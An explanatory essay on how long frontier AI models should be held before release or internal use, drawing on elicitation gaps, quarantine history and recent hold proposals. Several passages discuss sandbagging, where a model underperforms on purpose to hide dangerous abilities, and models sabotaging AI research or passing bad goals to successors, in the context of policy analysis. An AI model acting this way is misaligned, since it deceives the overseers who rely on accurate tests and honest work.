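# How long to hold a new AI model before release when dangerous capabilities are found late

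## What a hold is for and why dangerous capabilities surface late

A hold is a period in which an AI developer may test a finished model but delays a specific use of it, usually public release. The delayed use can also be internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model for ordinary work. The usual purpose of a hold is to give testers time to learn whether a model can do something dangerous before many people have it. Holds matter most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Some developers now fix the length of a hold in advance.

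It is hard to decide how long a hold should last because some of a model's abilities are still unknown when training ends. Nobody can read everything a model can do from its weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, so people mostly find out by trying things. A dangerous ability may go unnoticed for weeks or months until someone tries the right thing, and by then the hold may have ended.

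### Dangerous capabilities and how testers look for them

Developers worry about a fairly short list of dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, names three that testers typically look for: helping someone develop and deliver chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating sophisticated cyberattacks; and carrying out AI research autonomously. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people in charge of it. The system card (the safety document published with a model) for OpenAI's November 2026 models, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), still covers much the same threats, with assessments of biology, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

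AI research differs from the other dangerous capabilities because a model that is good at training other models does no direct harm. The worry is that later models would arrive sooner, leaving less time to check each one.

For weapons, the test is whether someone with basic training gets further with the model than without it, since plenty of dangerous biology is already in libraries. The easiest check compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A harder one tests whether the model supplies a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. The most direct has novices carry out a core part of an attack in simulation, some with the model and some without, and measures how much more often the first group succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated tests run quickly but often miss a good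 deal, while studies with experts or novices give better evidence but take longer.

All of these depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the aim as an upper bound, meaning a score that the model will not beat in real use. Testers choose a measure of harm, build a safer stand-in task, push the model as hard as they can on that task, and extrapolate from the result to the harm itself. Late discoveries come from the pushing, because a failure at that step is ambiguous. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have been tested badly, and testers can't tell which from the score alone.

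### A gap of thirty points in a harmless test

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows on a test and what it would show under better elicitation. A current example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. The games are harmless, and people can solve all of them.

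OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test setup and 100% with an adapted one (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The model was the same in both tests, but the harness differed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model, including the tools it can reach, what it remembers between requests, and how its working context is managed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, described the two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when it tested an earlier model. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

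The earlier model's results also show that a test can look thorough and still mislead. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. A tester with only that harness could reasonably have taken 62.7% for the ceiling. With the adapted harness, the model scored 98.0% at the low setting. Its best run with that harness scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the best standard run. A larger computing budget would not have revealed the missing ability, which appeared only with a different setup.

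The example has limits. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can compare different developers' models on equal terms, and nobody offered 70.3% as an upper bound. A gap in puzzle games also doesn't show how large the gap is in virology or hacking. The gap varies between models too. Faisal gives 49.8% and 97.5% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, a wider gap than Astra's, so testers can't correct their scores by adding thirty points. But if a test of a dangerous capability produced the same pattern of scores, and a rule forbade release above 80%, the same model would pass or fail depending on which harness the testers had.

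### Why discovery comes late

One mundane reason capabilities surface late is that nobody tried hard enough to find them. OpenAI's staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten several video games, did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, so they went through its attempts. The official harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model in effect had to work out the game afresh each turn. OpenAI switched on two settings that were already in use in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

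Where effort is the problem, a hold helps only through the hours of skilled work done during it. A developer can shorten the hold to some extent by adding testers, such as twice as many for half as long, but a study with novices still takes as long as the novices need.

The problem is harder when the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More hours of ordinary prompting may not expose it. Redwood Research examines one remedy, which is to train the model further on dangerous tasks, so that holding back lowers its reward, and then test it on tasks kept out of that training. This works only if the model also holds back during the training, because otherwise there is nothing to correct. A model that sandbags on just the few tasks that matter most could escape detection. Redwood Research doubted that the models of its day could be so selective. That doubt now looks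 dated, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among the things that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about.

Sometimes testers do everything anyone knows how to do and still miss a capability, because the technique that would have revealed it does not exist yet. The ARC Prize contest produced a harmless example in 2026. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers with a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. A team that tested a model before the method existed could not be blamed for leaving it out. According to Redwood Research, a developer's red team, the people who play the attacker, can stand in for a lone terrorist because it is larger and more skilled, but it probably cannot stand in for every machine-learning researcher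 in the world and whatever they will invent next year.

Holding the model longer helps here, and adding testers does little, because outside researchers develop new techniques at their own pace. They do not need access to the held model, because they invent methods on public models and the developer's testers then try those methods on the new one. A one-month hold catches roughly one month of the field's inventions. New methods keep appearing after the hold ends, so Redwood Research recommends rerunning the tests periodically as methods improve. Rerunning them helps only if the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still respond. It does not help with open weights, which are model parameters published for download, because nobody can recall them.

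People disagree about how much hidden ability remains for future techniques to find. Developers already train their models intensively on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so it is plausible that little easy-to-reach ability remains hidden there. This is less plausible for messy work with no automatic check, or for tasks that no developer has a commercial reason to train for. Help with biological weapons, one of the things a hold is supposed to catch, has both features.

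Other dangers appear only in wide or long use. Among millions of users, some will make an odd request that no tester thought of. Some abilities may appear only when a model works for days on one task, or when many copies work together. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in ten million draws out a dangerous ability. A team that runs 100,000 comparable test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A public service that handles ten million conversations a day has about a 63% chance of producing it on the first day. Good testers do better than chance because they look for specific dangers, but they can look only for dangers they have thought of.

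A developer could lock a model away for a year and learn nothing about how the public would use it. The Frontier Model Forum expects some insight to come from watching a wider community use earlier models, but that evidence is about those models. To learn about the new one, the developer needs a staged release, which opens access to successively larger groups, with a decision before each step. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when its *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations that day and for paying users over the following days. Steps only days apart leave little time for a rare problem to show up. Internal deployment is another way to gather experience of long use, but if the danger is automated AI research, the trial itself carries that risk, because the model would do such research inside the developer's own offices.

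### Finding, preparing and slowing

So far, this section has treated the hold as time to search for dangerous capabilities. People also give two other reasons for a hold, and they can't settle how many weeks it should last if they have different purposes in mind.

One purpose of a hold is preparation. If testers show in the first week that a model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, a hold meant only to discover dangerous capabilities could end there. But the developer still needs safeguards that block misuse, and the people who maintain the software need time to repair it, ideally with the model's help. The right length then depends mainly on how fast they work rather than on how long discovery takes. Software is the favourable case because its maintainers can patch it. Defences against a new pathogen, such as vaccines, can take far longer than any hold a company is likely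 to accept, so the developer would have to rely on safeguards around the model or not release it.

The other reason for a hold is to slow development itself. If a new model can do a good share of AI research, a developer that uses it for that research immediately will have the next model sooner. A waiting period is a hold that bars the developer from using a new model to build later ones. Because the delay is itself the benefit, clean test results are no reason to shorten it. The waiting period also has to cover use inside the company. If the public has to wait while the developer's researchers use the model every day, the hold does little to slow development and widens the gap between what the company has and what outsiders know about.

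If testers run out of new ideas after three weeks but software maintainers need ten weeks for their repairs, a three-week hold on public release leaves the maintainers seven weeks short. A ten-week hold gives both groups enough time, but it barely slows development if staff use the model throughout. The purposes of a hold can also conflict. Maintainers need early access to the model, but every organisation that gets it is another place where misuse can start. Each one also adds to the varied use that reveals what testers miss.

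### The comparison with quarantine

Public health has faced a version of the search problem for much longer. Under quarantine, people who may have caught a disease but do not look ill stay apart from others until it is reasonably clear that they are not infected. The stages of quarantine correspond to those of a model's release.

| Quarantine | Hold on a model |
|---|---|
| Exposure: the person may now be infected | Training: the model may now have a dangerous capability |
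| Incubation: infection without symptoms | Search: a capability that nobody has shown yet |
| Symptoms | Discovery |
| Release from quarantine | Release of the model |

A hold before release resembles a quarantine. The discovery time, which runs from the start of the hold until someone first shows the dangerous capability, corresponds to the incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms. Both vary from case to case, so any fixed length will be too short for some. A false clearance is the release of a model whose dangerous capability nobody has found yet, like a traveller who leaves quarantine healthy and falls ill two days later. The residual risk is the probability that such a capability is still undiscovered when the hold ends. A hold delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones, just as uninfected travellers lose as many days to quarantine as infected ones. One difference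 is that symptoms appear whether or not a doctor is looking, while people usually find a capability by searching for it, so discovery times depend partly on how hard they search.

The main difference is that an incubation period has a biological limit. The body changes little while an infection runs its course, and after long enough almost everyone who will fall ill has done so. Health authorities can use past cases to see how long the delays last and set the length of a quarantine accordingly. Discovery times have no such limit. The model's weights stay the same during the hold, but the methods for eliciting its capabilities keep improving, and a technique published in month twelve can reveal what eleven months of competent testing missed. A longer hold will still catch more, but no hold is long enough for a developer to say that a capability, if present, would have been found by now.

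## How quarantine lengths were chosen and revised

Several well-known quarantines began before anyone had records of how long past patients took to fall ill. Officials picked a length and changed it when they learned more or when the burden became hard to bear. A developer setting its first hold on an AI model also has few past cases to go on. The histories of plague, the Apollo Moon landings, Ebola, COVID-19 and rabies show where the lengths came from and how well they worked.

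### Plague

Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, was an Adriatic port that depended on trade between east and west. On 27 July 1377, its Great Council decreed that newcomers from places with plague had to spend 30 days in a restricted place before entering the city, to see whether they developed symptoms. Closing the port would have been disastrous, according to *The Old Port of Dubrovnik* (2002), so the council wanted to keep plague out while letting trade continue.

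According to *Learning from the past in the COVID-19 era*, the decree also required residents who entered the isolation area, and anyone who took food in without the council's permission, to stay there for 30 days. In effect, the council treated each new contact as a new exposure that required the full wait.

The wait later grew to 40 days, and the word "quarantine" comes from the Italian for forty. Accounts differ on who made the change. *Osler and the Infected Letter* credits Marseille, in 1383. *Preventive Measures against Pandemics from the Beginning of Civilization to Nowadays* reports that Ragusa restated its 30-day wait in 1397 and that the Venetian Senate moved to 40 days only in 1448.

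Nobody knows why officials chose 40 days. Tognotti (2013), in *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*, lists several possible reasons: Hippocratic ideas about acute illness, the importance of the number four to the Pythagoreans, Jesus's forty days in the desert, and a belief that foul air took forty days to leave bodies and goods. *Etymologia* (2013) adds Noah's flood and the possibility that 40 days worked better than 30. These explanations are compatible. Officials who had seen 30 days fail might well have moved to the next number with religious significance, though that is a guess. Only the theories about illness and foul air concern how long the danger lasts, and the foul air theory was wrong.

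Forty days worked anyway, with a large safety margin that officials didn't know they had. Tognotti notes that it was longer than plague's incubation period and long enough for infected fleas and the plague bacterium to die. Nobody calculated the residual risk, but it was probably small for people who really did stay apart for 40 days.

When cholera reached Europe in 1830, health officials fell back on the methods they had used for plague, with less success. Tognotti judges quarantine almost irrelevant as a main defence against cholera or yellow fever, except on small islands that could turn every ship away. Opponents complained that it damaged commerce and gave people a false sense of security, which kept them from taking precautions that would have helped. The argument continued for decades and progressed only after scientists had identified the organisms responsible. Governments then began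 to consider cholera, plague and yellow fever separately, and agreed new international rules in 1903, more than five centuries after the plague rule was introduced. Setting a single hold length for every dangerous capability of an AI model would repeat the mistake of treating different diseases alike, because the ability to find software flaws and the ability to give laboratory advice may take very different lengths of time to surface.

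### The Apollo crews

NASA's quarantine of astronauts returning from the Moon is the closest historical match to a hold on a new AI model, because nobody had ever seen the hazard. In July 1964 the Space Science Board, which advised the US government on space research, held a conference on the risk of bringing lunar organisms to Earth. The participants could not rule out life on the Moon and recommended holding the astronauts for at least three weeks, according to the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002).

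An interagency committee of health, agriculture and space officials later set the period at 21 days or more. It had no lunar disease to study, so it reasoned from diseases on Earth. According to NASA's *Biomedical Results of Apollo*, most disease agents on Earth cause evident symptoms within 21 days of exposure, and most of those that cause epidemics spread in less time. But rabies often takes longer than three weeks to cause symptoms, and a lunar organism might have been slower still.

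The 21 days was a minimum that could be extended. Under the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination's *Quarantine Schemes for Manned Lunar Missions*, healthy astronauts would leave after 21 days. An astronaut who fell ill could also leave on time if doctors traced the illness to an ordinary Earth infection or found that it was not infectious. If they could not explain the illness, the quarantine could continue until a NASA medical team recommended ending it. The same design is sensible for a hold on a model, because an unexplained test result is a better reason to wait than a preset date.

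The rocks stayed in quarantine longer than the people because the committee wanted biological tests done on the rocks first. Those tests took 50 to 80 days (Compton, 1989, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*). The first crew therefore went home before the tests were complete, under continuing medical surveillance.

The tests had to fit the material and time available. Wolf Vishniac, a biologist on the committee, pointed out in early 1967 that the proposed tests would use a great deal of lunar material, and asked what would happen if the astronauts brought back only dust. He suggested looking only for infectious organisms instead of any sign of life. By June the committee had settled on a plan that needed 1.2 kilograms, or 5% of the expected 24, according to Compton. NASA also chose not to test for poisons, because they do not multiply. These choices were reasonable, but each meant that a clean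 result showed less about whether the material was safe.

Nobody could calculate the residual risk, because that required knowing how likely it was that lunar organisms existed and how much their incubation times varied. For planning, NASA assumed that dangerous organisms existed, although it thought this very unlikely, and used the incubation times of organisms on Earth.

Gaps in containment were a larger problem than the length of the quarantine. The recovery ship was originally supposed to lift the sealed capsule aboard with the astronauts inside. No American aircraft carrier had a deck crane rated to do that in high seas, so the crew climbed out into a raft on the open ocean. The capsule also vented air into the atmosphere on its way down. NASA considered a filter for the vent but rejected it because it would have weighed 30 pounds. The National Research Council traces these decisions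 to a rule that human life came before quarantine. Under the same rule, doctors would have taken a critically ill astronaut out to a hospital. A lunar infection might have caused just such an illness, so the quarantine could have ended when it was most needed.

After the samples reached the laboratory in Houston, a ruptured glove exposed two technicians and a leaking steriliser exposed four more, according to Compton. The Deccan Herald reported that the historian Dagomar Degroot counted 24 workers exposed in the weeks after Apollo 11 returned and found that NASA had largely hidden the failures from the public. NASA acknowledged some of the leaks but maintained that containment had never been compromised. The National Research Council disagreed and wrote that the programme "would have to be judged a failure". It concluded that if the samples had carried deadly microbes, they would have infected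 the Earth in the Pacific and again in Houston.

Many of the staff did not believe in the hazard, which was part of the trouble. They thought the Moon was obviously sterile and knew the hatch had been opened in the Pacific, so careful work in Houston seemed pointless to them. Many breaches went unreported. AI developers could face the same problem if researchers waiting for a model are confident that it is safe.

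NASA dropped the quarantine in steps. In January 1970, after two landings had caused no illness, the interagency committee agreed to recommend ending it for crews. The Space Science Board accepted this in general but wanted to keep it for Apollo 13, because that mission was due to land in the highlands and the first two had sampled the lunar plains. Apollo 13 never landed, and NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because the crew planned to drill a deep core, which might differ from the surface material. After that mission also caused no illness, NASA ended the requirement in spring 1971, as Compton recounts.

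The Board's reasoning is more useful for AI than the 21-day figure. A clean record is evidence about the next case only to the extent that the next case resembles the earlier ones. A model trained by a new method is more like the highland site than like another sample from the plains. The record also gave no evidence that 21 days was the right length, because there were no infections and so nobody learned how long one would take to appear.

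### Ebola

Health authorities have also long used 21 days for people exposed to Ebola, where they had actual cases to draw on. The engineer Charles Haas could not establish where the rule came from. In *On the Quarantine Period for Ebola Virus* (2014), he suggests it may be the longest incubation period observed in an early outbreak, either in Zaire in 1976 or in Uganda in 2000. Studies of both outbreaks reported a maximum of 21 days. The Zaire study covered 109 cases of person-to-person spread, with a mean incubation period of 6.3 days.

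The longest incubation period seen in a small outbreak is a poor limit for quarantine, because a larger outbreak will usually include a longer one. The curves that epidemiologists fit to incubation periods also have no upper end, so some cases will always fall beyond any chosen day, and it is more useful to estimate what share of cases that is.

Haas compared several published analyses to find out. Gerardo Chowell and colleagues had studied outbreaks in Congo and Uganda. Lekone and Finkenstädt, and separately Eichner and colleagues, had studied the same Congo outbreak. A World Health Organization (WHO) team had just published figures from the first nine months of the West African epidemic. Three of these estimates assume an exponential curve, in which an infected person who is still well has the same chance of falling ill each day. With a mean incubation period of m days, the share of cases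 still to come after t days is e^(−t/m). The last column below follows from the means and curve shapes that Haas reports.

| Outbreak and analysis | Mean incubation (days) | Curve | Cases later than day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda 2000, Chowell | 3.35 | Exponential | 0.2% |
| Congo 1995, Chowell | 5.30 | Exponential | 1.9% |
| Congo 1995, Lekone and Finkenstädt | 10.11 | Exponential | 12.5% |
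| Congo 1995, Eichner | 12.7 | Lognormal | about 5% |
| West Africa 2014, WHO | 11.4 | Gamma | 5% |

Haas puts the share of late cases at 0.2% to 12% in the abstract and 0.1% to 12% in the text, where the lowest figure comes from the 1976 outbreak. Much of this variation comes from the choice of curve. The longest mean in the table, 12.7 days, does not give the largest share of late cases. The lognormal and gamma curves rise to a peak and then fall, keeping more cases near the middle. An exponential curve makes the first day after infection the most likely day for symptoms to appear, which is a strange assumption because the virus has to multiply first.

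About 5% looks like the best single figure, since it comes from the largest set of cases (4,010) and a more plausible curve. It may be somewhat low, because data collected during an epidemic can miss the slowest cases. Catching 95% of cases even on the most pessimistic Congo estimate would require a quarantine of about 31 days.

These are shares of infected people, and most people in quarantine are not infected. *Quantifying the Risk and Cost of Active Monitoring for Infectious Diseases* estimates that a person with a recognised exposure in the United States would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing Ebola. If 5% of such cases appear after day 21, about 1 person in 20,000 would fall ill after release. If 12% do, it would be about 1 in 8,000. The residual risk after a hold on an AI model likewise depends on both the probability that the model has a dangerous capability to discover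 and the share of such discoveries that come late.

Haas wanted authorities to set the length by weighing the cost of each extra day against the harm from people released too early, but he did not propose a new length himself. Total cost is lowest at the length where one more day costs as much as it saves. Haas instead suggested the length where the two cost curves cross, which may be different. But he was right that no one can choose a length from a table of incubation periods without first deciding how much risk to accept.

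Authorities kept the 21-day limit. *A review of epidemiological parameters from Ebola outbreaks* found that past incubation periods ranged from 1 to 21 days and cited this as support for the rule, but it had excluded one extreme outlier. Leaving out a case that exceeded the limit makes the limit look firmer than it is. The same review notes that officials wait 42 days, twice the 21-day limit, before declaring an outbreak over. They accept more risk when releasing one person than when ending the whole response, which makes sense because ending the response too early could do much more harm. *Ongoing guidance for infectious disease care for migrants and immigrants*, a clinical review from 2026, still gives the typical incubation period as 2 to 21 days.

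### COVID-19

For COVID-19, health agencies soon had enough data to estimate how much each day of quarantine helped. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began with 14 days, based on estimates of the upper end of the incubation period. Symptoms alone were an unreliable sign of infection, because an estimated 20% to 40% of infected people never developed any but could still infect others.

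In December 2020 CDC added two shorter options. Exposed people with no symptoms could leave after day 10 without a test, or after day 7 with a negative one. CDC's *Options to Reduce Quarantine for Contacts of Persons with SARS-CoV-2 Infection* estimated the residual risk at about 1% for the first option, with an upper limit of about 10%, and about 5% for the second, with an upper limit of about 12%. CDC scientists had modelled the risk for people who left on different days with a laboratory (PCR) test, a rapid antigen test, or no test. Each cell gives the middle estimate, with the range in brackets.

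| Test before leaving | Leave after day 7 | Leave after day 10 | Leave after day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% (10.3–22.1) | 1.4% (0.1–10.6) | 0.1% (0.0–3.0) |
| Antigen | 5.5% (3.1–11.9) | 1.1% (0.1–9.5) | 0.1% (0.0–2.9) |
| PCR | 4.0% (2.3–8.6) | 0.3% (0.0–2.4) | 0.0% (0.0–1.2) |

The percentages give the share of an infected person's total transmission that would still happen after release. A figure of 1.4% does not mean that 1.4% of people leaving quarantine are infectious. The brief also cites unpublished University of Utah estimates that account for how many people are infected. With a test that catches 90% of infections, the risk after seven days was 0.25% where 1% of the community had the virus and 1.38% where 5% did.

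On the middle estimates, the last four days of the old 14-day rule cut the remaining transmission from 1.4% to 0.1%, and a PCR test at day 10 achieved most of the same reduction. The ranges around these estimates are wide, though, and 10 days without a test might have left as much as a tenth of transmission. CDC (2020) still recommended 14 days as the best way to reduce the risk, but called the alternatives acceptable. For people who left early, the agency replaced the remaining days of quarantine with lighter restrictions, requiring them to watch for symptoms and wear masks through day 14.

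The agency's main argument for the change was that more people might comply with a shorter quarantine. A long one could cost people income and harm their health, and the prospect of it might keep infected people from naming their contacts or contacts from answering the phone. The agency did not show that shortening quarantine would increase compliance, and it asked health departments to collect data on whether it did.

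A shorter quarantine can prevent as much transmission as a longer one if it raises compliance slightly. Suppose 70% of contacts complete a 14-day quarantine and the rest ignore it entirely. On the middle estimates, a 10-day rule would prevent as much transmission if 71% completed it. On the most pessimistic estimate for 10 days, 78% would have to complete it. In practice, some people under the 14-day rule would stay home for 10 days and then give up, and shortening the rule would not prevent any more transmission from them.

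The cut in December 2021 was much more contentious. As the Omicron variant spread fast, the agency reduced quarantine to five days, followed by five days in a mask, for exposed people who were not up to date with their vaccines. It made the same change to isolation, the separation of people known to be infected, for those who had no symptoms or were getting better. Officials argued that most transmission happens shortly before and after symptoms begin. The agency's director, Rochelle Walensky, also said the decision had a lot to do with what people would tolerate.

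Critics of the CDC's 2021 rule, including the American Medical Association, objected mainly that infected people could leave isolation without a negative test. The objection was strong because a year earlier the CDC had required a test to leave quarantine at day 7, and its model had put the remaining transmission risk without one at 10.7%. Those figures no longer applied directly, since Omicron had a shorter incubation period and many more people were vaccinated. But the CDC had published the residual risk of each option in 2020, while in 2021 it relied more openly on what the public would accept. It is legitimate to consider both, but an agency that cites only public acceptance makes it hard to judge how much safety it has given up.

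### Rabies in Britain

For most of the twentieth century, dogs and cats entering Britain spent six months in quarantine kennels. Rabies symptoms usually appear weeks or months after infection but occasionally take longer than six months, so the quarantine left some risk. The rule lasted because Britain was free of the disease, its sea border made controls practical, and owners paid most of the cost.

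Vaccines gave the government an alternative. In 1998 an expert group under the lawyer Ian Kennedy compared the chance of importing rabies under quarantine with the chance under vaccination and checks. It recommended replacing quarantine with the new system for pets from the European Union and certain rabies-free islands. The Pet Travel Scheme, which began in February 2000, required owners to have the animal microchipped and vaccinated, obtain a blood test showing that the vaccine had worked, and carry documents to prove it.

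The scheme did not save any time at first. An animal still had to wait six months after the blood sample before it could enter Britain, although it could now wait at home. The blood test showed that the animal had antibodies to protect it from new infections, but not that it had been free of rabies before it was vaccinated. The test could not fully replace the wait, because only time would reveal an infection that was already incubating.

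Britain shortened the wait in 2012, when it adopted the EU's rules. Pets from the EU and other listed countries then needed a rabies vaccination and a 21-day wait, with no blood test. Rabies had become much rarer in western Europe, and the government's risk assessment found that the change would raise the risk but leave it very low. Officials could shorten the wait because fewer animals were likely to be infected, even though the incubation period had not changed.

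### Patterns across the cases

Authorities usually based their first quarantine length on custom, an analogy or a handful of outbreaks. That was often the best they could do, and developers will probably choose the first hold on an AI model in a similar way. People may then trust the number more than its origin justifies, as they did with the 21 days for Ebola. A developer can guard against this by writing down at the start why it chose the length and what would lead it to revise it.

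Better data led to shorter quarantines for COVID-19, but the Ebola quarantine stayed the same length even though Haas had shown that some cases would appear after it ended. The difference seems to come from pressure, since millions of people had to quarantine for COVID-19 and few ever have to for Ebola. AI developers are under constant commercial pressure to release, so they are likely to act faster on evidence that a hold is too long than on evidence that it is too short.

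Tests replaced days of quarantine when they could detect the hazard itself, as a PCR test did, or when they let officials rule out one route by which it could arrive. The rabies blood test is more limited because it measures antibodies and can't show that an animal is uninfected. Similarly, working safeguards reduce the harm from a model's hidden capability, but evidence that they work doesn't show that the capability is absent.

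In two of the cases, the quarantine had a bigger weakness than its length. Doubling the Apollo quarantine to 42 days would not have contained anything that escaped when the hatch was opened in the Pacific, and a 14-day rule had little effect on people who ignored it. A developer has the same problem if it debates whether to hold a model for two weeks or four while hundreds of its staff already use it.

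## Deciding what the hold blocks and when its clock starts

The length of a hold means little until someone has decided what the hold blocks, which models it covers, when it starts, what ends it and who can change it. A 30-day hold might block only public release, while the developer's staff use the model every day, or it might block staff use too. The 30 days might start when training ends or when outside testers get access.

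### Which use to block

The US government's scheme concerns release to outsiders. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). A developer can volunteer to give federal agencies access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. These partners include operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30 days is a maximum for the government's access, not a minimum wait, so a developer can hand over a model just three days before release. The developer's own staff can use the model throughout.

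METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, objects to rules that treat a model as safe until release. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use already carries risks of misuse and of models acting against their developer's intentions. Someone could also steal the stored weights. A hold can cover internal use, but it doesn't prevent theft, which depends on security.

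*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, goes further and argues that delaying public release alone may do harm. If a company automates its research with a model that has bad goals, the model can pass those goals on to its successors, and by the time a dangerous successor reaches the public it may be too late to act. Outsiders also know less about what is coming while release is delayed. The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows internal deployment and development.

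Anthropic adopted a waiting period on research in November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work (Parekh 2026, *AI*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, also proposed a law that would make all frontier developers wait, at first for 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his description of it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". They also point out that the design is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

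Anthropic's current rules let its researchers start using a new model on day 15 but set no date for public release, which is the gap that *Beware delaying public deployment* warns about. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (filters that detect harmful requests) improve, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

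Anna Wang (2026) proposes a broader hold in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It would bar all internal use except safety testing, with a wait that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule applies to each checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Wang decided against also barring developers from training the next checkpoint during the wait, for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each one paused their training. Researchers would also keep inventing better methods during the pause, so capabilities could jump when training resumed.

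The longest proposed hold is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. They expect companies would then usually release a model to the public before using it for research, which reverses the present order.

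Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would make that reversal compulsory, so that a model needs 90 days of public use before it can help to build its successor. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for this work, because monitoring that can't catch a user making a weapon can't be trusted to catch a model sabotaging research. The argument is good on monitoring but weaker on misuse, because a company's engineers are much less likely to want a pathogen than someone among millions of strangers. A model could therefore be unfit for release and still fairly safe for internal use. Combining Patel's rule with a full 30-day review before release would keep a model from working on its successor for at least 120 days.

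| Rule or proposal | Length | Use it delays | Start of clock | Status | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Release to trusted partners | Counts back from planned release | Voluntary, signed June 2026 | Secure innovation and stronger cyber defence |
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | Research to make later models more capable | End of training | Company experiment, November 2026 | Slowing AI self-improvement |
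| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | Improving the next model | End of training | Proposal | The same |
| Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | Registration of the checkpoint | Proposal | Testing before internal use |
| Lifland and colleagues | 9 months | Any AI research | End of training | Proposal | Slower progress, and later risk of models sabotaging research |
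| Patel | 90 days | Building the next model | Public release | Proposal | Public awareness and practice at correcting models |

### Which models to cover

Developers train many models that pose no new danger, so most of these rules need a way to exclude them. The US order applies to "covered frontier models", which agencies identify with a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A cyber benchmark is a poor guide to other dangers, since a model could be unremarkable at hacking and still usefully help a novice with a pathogen.

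The secrecy also causes problems. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), the Federation of American Scientists complained that the order gives no public definition of a covered model and that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation wants assessments carried out by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, and it wants the criteria for choosing trusted partners published. Its complaints came more than two months after the agencies' 1 August deadline for designing the framework.

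Under Wang's definition, the rule covers a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below an absolute capability floor never have to wait. Someone still has to decide what "substantially" means, but the comparison is at least with a specific model.

The nine-month rule uses a model's age, so it doesn't require measuring capability. The difficulty is that auditors have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to do this with practice. They also mention the alternative of capping the capability score of any model used in research, but that would require measuring capability.

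### Which checkpoint starts the clock

Wang says the clock could start at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version that the developer eventually deploys. An early start delays the developer least because the wait overlaps with training. But the testers then spend the wait on a model that nobody will use, and later training may add the dangerous capability. Starting at the final checkpoint avoids both problems but requires a new wait after every late correction. Starting at a similar checkpoint is a compromise, but it works only if someone can judge similarity, and a small amount of extra training can change behaviour a good deal.

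Testers already work with versions that differ from the product. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for seven days before the model's release in February 2025. The compiler of this list researched it with an AI model and spot-checked the results.

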